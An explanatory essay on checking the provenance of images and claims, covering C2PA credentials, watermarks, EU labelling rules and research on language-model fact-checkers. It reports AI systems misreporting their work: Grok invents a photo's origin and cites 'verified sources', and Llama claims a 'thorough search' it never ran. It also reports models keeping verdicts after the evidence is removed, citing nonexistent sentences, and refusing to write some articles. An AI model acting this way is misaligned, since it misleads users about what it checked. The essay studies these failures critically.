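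In 2025, a flaw in a Nikon camera had much the same effect as a stolen signing key. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how the photographer Adam Horshack used the camera's multiple-exposure mode to make it sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued, but the available checking tools did not look for revocations by default, so they still accepted the picture unless that check was switched on. The revocation also hurt honest users, because Nikon told them that the credentials on their own photographs no longer counted as proof of provenance.

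Even a flawless credential does not cover a caption that someone else adds to the picture. In March 2026, somebody posted genuine footage of a fire near Glasgow Central Station on X and claimed that it showed Tel Aviv. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that Grok repeated the false location and described a real photograph of the fire as AI-generated. A camera signature could have helped to correct the error about the photograph. It would have helped with the false location only if the signed data included the place or time of filming and X had left that data in the file.

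### Watermarks and fingerprints

An invisible watermark is a pattern hidden in the picture or sound itself, so it can remain when a platform strips the metadata. In C2PA's system, the watermark contains an identifier that software uses to retrieve a stored copy of the missing credential. If there is no watermark, the software can calculate a fingerprint from the picture's features and search for a near match. C2PA recommends that a person review fingerprint matches, because a near match may belong to a different picture. Both methods work only if somebody saved the credential in a repository the software can search.

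AI companies also watermark what their systems produce. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, writes that Google has been working with Apple, NVIDIA, OpenAI and other companies as it develops such tools, including its SynthID watermark. Finding a company's mark is good evidence that its system made or edited the file. The content may still be accurate, since an AI-drawn chart can contain correct figures. A file with no mark may have come from a camera or from a generator that adds none, or editing may have damaged the mark.

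### Adoption and legal duties in late 2026

In February 2026, C2PA announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. TikTok joined its steering committee in July; Google, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon had joined in 2024. These counts of organisations don't measure how many of the pictures people see still have a credential attached.

C2PA planned to freeze its interim trust list on 1 January 2026 and move to one for products that have passed its conformance programme. Files signed under the old list while their certificate was valid still count as valid by the old standard, but C2PA encourages software makers to show users the difference between these files and those signed under the new list.

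Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty applied from 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date, and from 2 December 2026 to older ones. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the later date comes from an amending regulation published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July.

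Since 2 August, the Act has separately required clear, visible labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text published on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code is voluntary and sets out practical ways to comply. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the providers that have signed.

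These rules should make AI content easier to recognise when no one is trying to hide its origin. They do not require photographers to sign genuine pictures, and someone who wants to deceive can use a generator whose maker ignores the law, so a checker still cannot infer a picture's origin from the lack of a mark.

### One photograph from start to finish

On 2 August 2025, Omar Al-Qattaa of the news agency AFP photographed a severely underfed girl in Gaza City. When people on X asked Grok where the picture came from, Grok answered that it showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, in October 2018. The answer spread widely, and people accused Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker who had shared the photograph, of posting disinformation. AFP's report on the episode, carried by Arab News as *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025), gives enough detail to apply the five steps to the picture.

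The checker first leaves the post and looks for whoever made the picture. The credit leads to AFP and a named photographer. AFP identifies the girl as nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas, held by her mother, Modallala.

The next step is a reverse image search for an earlier copy. A single copy from before August 2025 would prove AFP wrong. If Grok was right, the picture had probably been online for almost seven years, so the search would have a good chance of finding one. If that chance were 90%, finding no copy would have a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of AFP's date. The checker should also find pictures of Amal Hussain and compare them with this one, since two starving children can look alike.

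People who were present when the picture was taken can confirm where it came from. Al-Qattaa took it, and Mariam's mother, who was also there, told AFP that Mariam had weighed 25 kilograms before the war and now weighed nine. No such witness supported the claim about Yemen.

The evidence looks weaker when we count its independent sources. The photographer and the mother are two witnesses, but the public hears both through AFP, which was defending its own picture. Newspapers that reprinted the photograph add no independent evidence. A cautious checker would want to hear from someone outside the agency who knew the family, or from a second photographer who had met them.

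When AFP asked Le Chat, an assistant from the French company Mistral, about the photograph, it also answered Yemen. That seemed to give this claim a second source too, but neither assistant had any way of knowing where the photograph was taken, and the two were probably no more independent than Grok and Perplexity.

To check the record, the checker could ask AFP for the original file and the frames taken just before and after it. An old picture with a new caption would be unlikely to come with a matching series from August 2025. For most purposes, though, a checker could stop before this step, because AFP had given a name, a date and a place, and had risked its reputation on a claim that a single earlier copy of the picture would have disproved.

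The photograph did not exist in 2018, so Grok cannot have traced it to that year. Grok probably guessed from the picture's appearance, perhaps by matching it to a well-known case. Appearance was very poor evidence here, because, as the technology ethics researcher Louis de Diesbach told AFP, such a picture could come from Yemen, Gaza or almost any country with a famine. An honest answer based on appearance alone would have listed several places. Grok instead named one child and one month, and when users challenged it, replied that it relied on "verified sources". It eventually admitted the mistake, then repeated the claim about Yemen the next day.

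The case does not show that Grok is biased about Gaza. De Diesbach thinks Grok has strong biases in line with Elon Musk's ideology, but that is one expert's opinion, and this case can't test it. Grok made other errors of the same kind. AAP FactCheck's *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* describes photographs from July 2025 that Grok said were taken in Yemen in 2016. The German broadcaster DW found that Grok had said a picture of a girl begging for food in Gaza was taken in Iraq in 2014. But journalists write about an assistant's mistakes and rarely about its correct answers, so their stories can't be used to work out an error rate. The Glasgow fire shows that Grok also misplaces pictures from outside Gaza.

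To measure a bias, researchers would need a large set of pictures of known origin, taken in many places and equally hard to identify. They could then check whether Grok attributes pictures from Gaza to the wrong place more often than pictures from elsewhere.

The broader problem of chatbots misjudging online content had not gone away a year later. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that several chatbots gave it misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims, even after it had published articles about them. (Assistants also make mistakes about news that users describe in words.)

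### People who have no paper trail

AFP could defend its picture because a staff photographer had taken it and the agency had interviewed the mother. A neighbour who photographed the same child on an old phone and posted the picture anonymously would have had almost none of that evidence, though the picture would have been just as true. The main objection to relying on provenance is that it favours people with documents, safe devices and press coverage, who are often not the people with the most to report.

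WITNESS, an organisation that helps people film human rights abuses, warned in its 2019 report *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* that if authentication tools mark some pictures as authentic, viewers may start to distrust all the others. Some people cannot get that mark because their phones are too old or their internet connection is poor. Others could get it but would be in danger if a file revealed who they were or where they had been.

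C2PA makes its credentials optional and lets users redact some sensitive data, but the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that companies could override these protections in practice. It adds that, according to C2PA's own study of possible harms, the technology could lead to people losing control over their personal information and to enforced suppression of speech.

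Wikipedia has had a similar dispute over text. Its verifiability rule requires editors to rely on published sources, which makes it hard to include knowledge passed on only by word of mouth. In 2011, a project led by the writer Achal Prabhala recorded interviews in India and South Africa and cited the recordings in articles. Supporters argued that the rule left out much of what people in poorer countries know. Critics replied that no editor or reviewer has checked an unpublished interview, so a reader can confirm what the speaker said but not whether it is right.

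Missing provenance should make a checker less confident in the finding, whether it supports the claim or not, but it should not count as proof that the claim is false. How much evidence a missing trail provides depends on the speaker's situation.

Suppose that 90% of genuine pictures from a certain news agency have a credential, and that 5% of fakes attributed to the agency do. A missing credential then has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, and lowers the probability that a picture is genuine from 50% to about 10%. Now suppose that only 1% of genuine pictures from a refugee camp have a credential, and that no fakes do. The ratio is 0.99, and the probability stays at almost 50%. A checker who gives a missing credential as much weight for the camp as for the agency will reject many genuine pictures from the camp.

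The same reasoning applies to a search for press coverage. OHCHR warns investigators that online information about some groups is scarcer than about others. Searches about rape, for example, may under-report attacks on men and boys, on older women, and within marriage. Finding no other report of such an attack is weak evidence that it did not happen. (Asylum seekers who fled without papers face a similar difficulty.)

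This reply only partly removes the unfairness. "Unconfirmed" is more accurate than "false", but if a newsroom publishes only confirmed reports, people without documents still go unheard. Accepting their claims without checking would not solve this, because liars could then pretend to have no records.

Checkers can reduce the disadvantage by doing more of the tracing themselves. OHCHR advises that knowing who made an online item is not generally critical to establishing its authenticity, because there are other ways to do so. An investigator can match the buildings in an anonymous video to a map, compare the sky with weather records for the day it was supposedly filmed, and look for a second person who filmed the same street.

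## Checking a written claim with a language model

A checker has to compare a written claim with other documents, because text has no skyline or shadows to match against a map. Suppose somebody posts that Sean Connery wrote to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A claim-checking system would first reduce the post to one checkable statement, that Connery refused the commercial in a letter to Jobs. It would then retrieve passages that look relevant, and a language model would compare them with the claim and give a verdict with an explanation.

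Parametric knowledge can affect every step. The model may fill in a missing name or year while it extracts the claim, or answer without searching. Parametric knowledge can also affect the search. HerO, an open fact-checking system, has a model write an imaginary fact-checking article about the claim, then looks for real documents that resemble it. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 for an article supporting the Connery story. The article cited a 2008 biography of Jobs by Walter Isaacson, but Isaacson's biography came out in 2011. HerO uses such an article only as a search query, so the mistake wouldn't count as evidence, but it could change which documents the search finds.

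The explanation can be misleading too. Bakke and Heggelund removed the search step, so Llama had no way to search and had to judge the Connery claim from memory. Its answer still reported finding no credible sources "after conducting a thorough search".

Llama gave a verdict from memory alone on 265 of 500 claims and answered "not enough evidence" on the other 235. With retrieved documents, the system gave that answer only 12 times. The two versions agreed on just 31% of the claims.

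Bakke and Heggelund then slanted the search by having Llama write imaginary articles that supported each claim, opposed it, or took a balanced view. Any two versions of the search had only about half of their retrieved documents in common, yet the share of claims receiving each label changed by at most four percentage points. Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the different documents may have had much the same content. Another possibility is that the model's labels depended only partly on the documents. Labels on individual claims may also have changed in ways that cancelled out in the totals. On a claim about the politician Matt Gaetz and hospice fraud, for example, the ordinary system and the slanted versions produced three different labels between them.

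Llama also refused to write at least one supporting article for 94 of the 500 claims, but refused to write an opposing one for only two. Many of those refusals were for claims like "5G causes COVID-19", where refusing does little harm. But when a claim sounds outrageous and is true, refusals would make the supporting documents harder to find.

### Classifiers that never saw the evidence

Researchers noticed this kind of problem years before ChatGPT. FEVER is a dataset of 185,445 claims that people wrote to be checked against Wikipedia, each labelled as supported, refuted, or lacking enough information. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on the claims without the evidence. It chose the right label 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same label.

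Most of this success came from the wording of the claims. FEVER's annotators often made a claim false by adding a negation, so 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training data were in refuted claims. General knowledge seems to have mattered much less. When Schuster and colleagues had another claim-only classifier represent words with random numbers instead of numbers learned from a large body of text, its accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 54.1%.

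They then built a test in which the claim's wording gave no clue to the correct answer. One original claim was that Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life, and the evidence against it connected him with a Los Angeles street gang. The researchers wrote new evidence stating that he was born in Havana and never left the country, which supports the claim. They also wrote a new claim to go with each piece of evidence. Every claim then appeared once with evidence that supported it and once with evidence that refuted it, so a classifier that ignored the evidence would score 50%.

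The leading FEVER system's accuracy dropped from 81.8% on the ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.7% on the new pairs. The accuracy of a system based on BERT, an early language model, dropped from 86.2% to 58.3%. Both systems were given the evidence but had evidently learned to judge many claims without using it.

A modern language model needs these giveaway phrases less, because it was probably trained on the Wikipedia articles and may have learned the answer from them.

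### Removing the evidence round by round

In a test designed by Deng and colleagues, a model receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences, gives its verdict, and names the sentences it relied on. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, repeating this for four rounds. Once the relevant sentences are gone, a sound checker should switch to "not enough information".

The models often kept their verdicts. Some cited an irrelevant sentence instead, while others cited nothing or gave sentence numbers that did not exist. In the table of FEVER results, the last two columns give the share of the original accuracy that remained, so lower is better.

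| Model | Accuracy at the start | Left after one removal | Left after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama after ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama after the proposed training | 96% | 1% | 0% |

The figures after one removal are hard to interpret because a document may contain a second sentence that supports the claim just as well, and a model that then cites that sentence is responding correctly. The figures after four removals are more informative, though some evidence could remain even then. By that point, Gemini and Qwen had almost entirely stopped giving the original verdicts. Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence, which seems too strong for those two. The conclusion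 fits Llama better, but even Llama kept only 7% of its accuracy after four rounds on a set of scientific claims.

Ordinary fine-tuning gave the most worrying result. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task, in this case claims with their evidence and the correct verdict. It raised Llama's accuracy from 83% to 96%, so anyone comparing accuracy scores would have chosen this version, but the model gave nearly the same verdicts when the evidence was removed.

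This may be partly because Deng and colleagues left out claims labelled "not enough information", so the fine-tuned model was apparently never trained on an example of that answer. But it still got about 86% of the verdicts right after four removals, far more than guessing between two labels would. Giveaway phrases in the claims could account for much of this. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a classifier given only FEVER's claims, with the "not enough information" cases removed, reached 79%. Such phrases probably don't explain all of it, since the fine-tuned Llama also kept more than 80% of its accuracy on three other datasets, whose claims came from other sources.

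### What the neurons can show

Deng and colleagues also looked inside a model for signs of parametric knowledge. They recorded how active its neurons (the small units that make up the network) were as it checked claims with evidence and then without any. For each condition, they selected the most active neurons that together accounted for 90% of the total activity. The two sets overlapped by 73.3%.

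The overlap is weak evidence that the model was answering from memory. Both tasks involve reading a claim in English and choosing a label, so we would expect a large overlap even if the model used the evidence properly. An overlap figure for an unrelated task would have helped as a comparison. Deng and colleagues put more weight on the neurons that did not overlap, arguing that those active only in the no-evidence condition reflect stored knowledge. But an active neuron may have no effect on the verdict. To test this, someone would have to switch those neurons off and see whether the verdict changed.

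A second analysis tracked the model's internal state just before it answered. As the evidence disappeared, that state generally moved towards the state the model had when it received no evidence. Some movement is unavoidable, since a prompt with less evidence is more like a prompt with none. The change was also small in places. On the scientific claims, the measure of alignment rose from 0.427 to 0.456, where 1 would mean movement in exactly the same direction.

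### Training a model to stop

Deng and colleagues propose a remedy called REAL, which trains the model on each claim twice. The model first sees the full document and learns to give the correct verdict and cite the evidence. It then sees the same document without that evidence and learns to answer "not enough information".

This works only if the second version contains no evidence. FEVER's annotators marked enough sentences to settle each claim but did not try to find all the evidence. Deng and colleagues therefore had three other models look for more, and counted a sentence as evidence when most of them agreed.

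After this training, Llama lost 99% of its accuracy on FEVER at the first removal, as the researchers wanted. Although it was trained only on FEVER, it also lost at least 92% of its accuracy on each of the other three datasets.

Initial accuracy on claims about climate change was lower with this training (75%) than with ordinary fine-tuning (84%). Some of the extra correct answers may have come from the model's memory. A user who only wants the right label might reasonably prefer them, but a newsroom that has to show readers where a verdict came from should not.

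All the models in this study were small or already old by the end of 2026, so the percentages don't describe today's best assistants. A model's size may affect how much it relies on evidence. Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, ran checkers on many subsets of the evidence to estimate how much each piece affected the verdict. Evidence seemed to have a substantial effect on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and less on the version with 8 billion. For a smaller fine-tuned classifier judging real-world claims, the evidence left most of the verdict unexplained. The unexplained part reflects both the claim's wording and the classifier's default habits, so it isn't a pure measure of memory.

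Bussotti and colleagues also warn that a model's list of the evidence it used does not establish that this evidence produced the verdict. Readers can use the citations to find the sources, but they still have to check them.

### Curated evidence and the answer key

Better evidence might help a model that has trouble with evidence. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated. The main comparison used 6,137 claims. Each model saw the claim and who had made it, then chose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answered that it had too little information.

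They scored the models with a measure called macro F1. Suppose a model rates 100 claims "False" and PolitiFact agrees on 60 of them. The model's precision for that rating is 0.60. If PolitiFact rated 80 claims "False" in total, the model found 60 of the 80, so its recall is 0.75. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for all six ratings, is 0.67 here. A model can't score well on it just by getting the most common ratings right.

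Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 without search or documents. The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the ones closest to the claim. The best setup, GPT-4o with nine summaries, raised the score from 0.27 to 0.90.

But every summary included PolitiFact's verdict. The database also contained the article about the claim being tested, and the search put it among the top six results 98% of the time. To score well, a model mostly had to recognise the matching summary and copy its rating. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason over it. The experiment can't support the conclusion about reasoning, because the models had little reasoning to do. Giving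 them the same summaries without the verdicts would have tested it.

The result is still useful because politicians and social media users repeat false claims, and a system that reliably finds an existing fact-check would save a lot of work. Such a system can't help with a claim that nobody has checked yet.

The difference between "False" and "Mostly False" is partly a matter of judgement, so a low starting score such as 0.27 doesn't mean that a model was wrong about the facts three times out of four. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3, a much older model, reached nearly 70% accuracy when it only had to choose between true and false.

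Models that reason at length before answering gained only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models much more, adding 0.50 to GPT-4o's score. GPT-4o with search linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers, so it too was often finding the published verdict. With search, Google's models scored lower than they did without it and almost never cited a web page.

### Claims that nobody has checked yet

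Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested how language models answer questions about a claim before its fact-check is published. From February 2026, its reporters put a neutral question about each claim to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models shortly before publishing their own article, and again afterwards. In the first five months they identified 39 major errors, 33 in answers given before publication and six in answers given after.

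Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos. About seven were about written claims, and at least one was a false rejection, in which Grok denied that the political party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales. Publication often helped, since several models corrected themselves and cited Full Fact's article. But when Grok withdrew an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, its corrected answer denied that he was the mayor.

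Full Fact did not report how many answers were correct, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the 39. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a channel for software developers instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to posts instead of the images. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its own website consistently debunked the same claims when Google repeated the test. Both companies make fair points about what an ordinary user would see. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the fact-checks were presumably online, so its result is little evidence of how Gemini handles a new claim.

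Other tests in 2026 were more favourable. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, August 2026) reports on a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and passed them on uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a test that put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main misinformation about the more sensitive civic questions, but the chatbots repeatedly presented outdated figures or policies as current.

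### When the surprising news is true

An out-of-date answer is worst when something unlikely has just happened. On 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. WIRED magazine asked four AI services about it shortly before 9 am Eastern time that day. According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, which quotes WIRED's article, the magazine used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with Perplexity, which advertises real-time answers.

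ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity answered that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025" and that any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's assistant did not make this mistake.

All four services could search the web, but they didn't necessarily do so for every question. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes a second test by the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University. On 5 January the center put WIRED's question to ChatGPT again, and this time ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. The version WIRED used had training data that ended in September 2024, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained it in two days. The Tow Center therefore infers that ChatGPT had not searched the first time. This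 inference is probably right, although nobody outside OpenAI could observe the decision about whether to search.

These services use automatic routing to decide which questions need a search, because searching costs money and slows the answer. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so gave it fewer computing resources. If so, the system treated a surprising question as suspicious, which made it less able to confirm that the event had happened.

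A model whose training ended in 2024 will contain no record of Maduro's capture in 2026, whether or not it took place. Under Bayes' rule, the missing record therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not lower the probability of the capture, which leaves the model with only its prior. As with the king of Siam, a low prior was a good reason to ask for more evidence, which a search would have found. Without a search, the right answer would have been that the model had no information about recent events.

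Searching more often brings its own errors. NewsGuard tests chatbots with prompts based on false stories. Figures reported by The Decoder show that ten leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of these prompts in August 2024 and none a year later, after many had gained web access. The share of answers that repeated the false story went from 18% to 35%. Part of that increase comes from answering questions that they would once have refused. Counting only the prompts they answered, the rise is from about 26% to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes the same changes as making the bots more useful and accurate on some prompts while spreading falsehoods on others. (A search can also return sources that contradict each other.)

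### The epistemia argument

Some researchers think these failures follow from what a language model is. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) uses the word "epistemia" for a situation in which linguistic plausibility replaces evaluation, and people feel they know something without anyone having judged it.

They argue, roughly, that nothing in the way a language model produces text distinguishes true sentences from false ones. The model calculates how likely each word is to come next, picks one, and repeats. It learned those probabilities from text, so they reflect how people write rather than how the world is. On this view, a bigger model estimates the probabilities better and so writes more fluently, but it still has no way to check what it writes. Adding search or other tools makes the system "more convincing rather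 than more knowing".

This describes the Connery answer well. Llama wrote "After conducting a thorough search", a likely phrase in a fact-check, without having searched. The same description also fits Perplexity's suggestion that a user asking about a real event had fallen for misinformation.

The fact that a model produces its output by choosing likely next words doesn't rule out its checking a claim against evidence. Suppose a claim dates a bridge to 1890, and the supplied passage gives 1894. For the next word of the verdict to be "refuted", the model has to respond to the difference between the two dates, so the likelihood of that word would depend on a comparison with the evidence. Whether a given model makes that comparison has to be tested by experiment. The results on removing evidence suggest that many models do it part of the time, and that training can make them do it far more consistently.

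Search can supply information that a model lacks, but somebody or something still has to judge the source. ChatGPT answered correctly about Maduro only because it searched, since the event was not in its training data. A sceptic can reply that it would have repeated a false report just as fluently, and the NewsGuard figures show that models do repeat false reports.

To check a claim that a column of figures adds up to 4,312, a model can write and run a short program that adds them. The result doesn't depend on which total sounds right, but the model may still have written the wrong program or copied a figure incorrectly.

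The clearest counterexample is a machine-checked proof. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules, so an invalid argument fails however persuasive it is. AI systems now write proofs that pass. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what was intended, but that is usually far less work than checking the whole proof.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues partly allow for this, since they accept that outputs can be grounded when "external mechanisms impose additional constraints". They could add, perhaps correctly, that Lean does the evaluating and the language model only makes suggestions. But somebody who wants to know whether a theorem holds is relying on the whole system, which does evaluate. Their argument is stronger for ordinary factual claims. No program can mechanically confirm that Connery never wrote a letter,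 and a reader can't tell from a confidently worded paragraph whether any checking took place.

### Deleting and reversing the evidence

A user can run small versions of the tests by Deng and by Schuster without any special software. For example, the user could start with the claim that the Forth Bridge in Scotland opened in 1890 and a short passage that gives the date. With web search turned off, the user pastes in both and asks whether the passage alone supports the claim, refutes it, or doesn't contain enough information. The answer should be "supports". This first run rules out a model that always answers "not enough information", which would otherwise pass the next check.

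The next step is to paste the passage without the opening date into a new conversation, so that the first answer can't influence the second. The verdict should change to "not enough information". If it doesn't, it helps to reread the passage before concluding that the model is wrong, because a leftover remark that the first passenger trains crossed in 1890 would still be evidence.

The next step is to reverse the test by changing the date in the passage to 1894 in another new conversation. The verdict should now be "refutes". The assistant can also say that the passage seems to be wrong, which is helpful as long as it keeps that separate from what the passage states. A model that still answers "supports" is relying on prior knowledge. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) describes a dataset called VitaminC that applies the same idea on a large scale, using pairs of nearly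 identical passages where one supports a claim and the other contradicts it.

It helps to include some claims that sound unlikely but that the passage clearly supports, because a model is most likely to reject those from memory. A single test case, such as the bridge, is also not enough. Even if a model judges 20 out of 20 claims correctly, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

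Neither check works directly on an assistant that searches the live web, since a user can't edit other people's pages. The nearest substitute is to ask the same question with search on and off. If the verdict is the same, the model could have answered from memory, so the user should open the cited pages to see whether they support the verdict.

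## How language models weigh sources that disagree

A search on whether the footballer Paul Pogba quit the French national team over President Macron's remarks about Islamist terrorism can return contradictory pages from the BBC and Iran's Mehr News Agency. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* to show that, after retrieval, a fact-checking system has to read both pages correctly and decide which publisher deserves more weight.

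### Reliable and unreliable news sites

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models take a publisher's reliability into account. Each model first answered a numerical question, such as what Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils was in 1984. The researchers then wrote "[Source] said the answer is [claim]. What do you think now?" and recorded how much the model changed its answer.

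The source was one of 132 news sites, half of which scored highly on a measure that combines several published reliability ratings. The claim was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three, so about one claim in five was true.

Over nearly 670,000 trials, the correlation between a site's reliability and how far the model's answer moved was 0.03, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 would mean that the answer always moved further for a more reliable site. The correlation with the site's popularity was about twice as large, at 0.07, but both were tiny.

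These figures may be low partly because the researchers measured movement in each question's own units, and an answer in the millions can move much further than a percentage, whatever the source. A second measure avoids this by comparing trials with the same question and the same multiplier. The models moved further for the more reliable site in 51% or 52% of these pairs, where chance is 50%. Ties counted as half, and the models often did not move at all, which also pulls this figure towards 50%. Even so, the results show little sign that a site's reliability affected how far the models moved.

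Ashkinaze and colleagues call this ability source discernment. They also measured truth discernment, which is whether a model moves further toward a claim when the claim is closer to the truth than the model's first answer. A model can't see the truth directly, so it can do well only by recognising which figures are plausible. GPT-5 did best, with a correlation of 0.22, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worst, with −0.25.

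Larger and newer models were mostly better at truth discernment but not at source discernment. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, for example, truth discernment rose from 0.08 to 0.22 while source discernment fell from 0.06 to 0.03, so the newer model made better use of content plausibility but not of provenance.

When a model's first answer was right and a source contradicted it, the model kept its answer 72% of the time on average. GPT-5 did so 92% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 53%. When models changed a wrong first answer, they moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it, but that balance depends on how many false claims the researchers included.

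A sensible model might treat "a website said so" as gossip and discount it whatever the website, so the researchers told GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that the models themselves had searched the web and found the claim on the site. Source discernment stayed about the same.

### Rating a source and using the rating

A model could neglect reliability because it misjudges sources, or because it judges them well enough but doesn't act on the judgement. To distinguish the two, Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving their new answer. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published scores, so the models judged reliability fairly well. The change in their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but at only 0.089 with the published scores.

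The researchers conclude that both failures occur, and that the second is substantial because 0.46 is far below 1. But 1 is too high a standard, because a model that is already confident, or whose answer already matches the claim, should barely update even when the source is excellent.

The 0.46 may also overstate how much the models used provenance, because they saw the claim before they rated the site. An absurd figure could lead a model both to rate the site low and to ignore the figure. Low ratings and ignored figures would then occur together even if the site's name made no difference. If each site's rating had stayed the same whatever it claimed, and reliability had affected the answers only through that rating, we would expect the answers to correlate with the published scores at roughly 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19. The actual correlation was less than half of that. This doesn't prove that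 the claims affected the ratings, but it is a good reason to collect ratings before a model sees any claims.

Asking for a rating still helped, since it raised source discernment from about 0.03 to 0.089. Three other prompts had mixed effects:

- Asking whether the original answer was correct helped models keep correct answers.
- Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved two measures of how well they responded to true and false claims.
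- Describing the task as Bayesian updating improved source discernment, but models then moved too readily and abandoned more correct answers.

### Countries that models know less about

The models' first answers were 93% more accurate for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, than for other countries. They were also 19% more accurate for years after 1993 than for earlier ones. Good sources therefore matter more for a question about Angola in 1984 than for one about France in 2015.

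Models made better use of sources when their first answers were more accurate, which is when they needed the sources less. Across 65 combinations of model and dataset, the accuracy of first answers had a correlation of 0.58 with the ratio of helpful to harmful changes. This is probably because a model that can roughly estimate an answer can detect a bad figure. A model that has little relevant knowledge must judge the figure mainly by the source's reliability, which these models barely used.

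The OECD gap concerns what models know about countries. Whether a speaker's own nationality affects a verdict needs a different test.

### An impossible confidence interval

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models combining several sources notice when a trustworthy colleague reports a number that cannot be right. They gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a number and asked for a single estimate. The number was the share of customers a company keeps, the return on advertising, or how common a disease was.

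One source, an analyst in the customer example, sometimes supported an estimate with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from a sample of 2,400. A confidence interval is a range that allows for chance variation in the sample. For a percentage, it extends on each side by about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.75 and n = 2,400, the margin of error is 1.7 percentage points, so the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. The analyst's interval is nearly 60 times too narrow, and getting one that narrow would take a sample of about eight million.

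Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's effect with a Source Preference Index:

index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

The index runs from 0, where the model follows the other sources, to 1, where it follows the analyst. In one thread, the other sources averaged about 82% and the analyst reported 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the interval "seems unrealistically precise", then estimated 52% to 55%, which gives an index between 0.82 and 0.91.

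The researchers measured the effect of statistics against a baseline in which the analyst described a sound method but gave no statistics. Adding valid statistics pulled the estimates further towards the analyst. Adding impossible statistics produced about 74% as much extra pull, averaged over the three topics. Impossible statistics should have added no pull, and arguably should have reduced trust in the analyst.

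The models often found the error when asked to review the analyst's message alone. On the customer example, they named the exact flaw in at least 95% of cases. But they also criticised every valid message they reviewed, so criticism from a model was not in itself evidence of an error.

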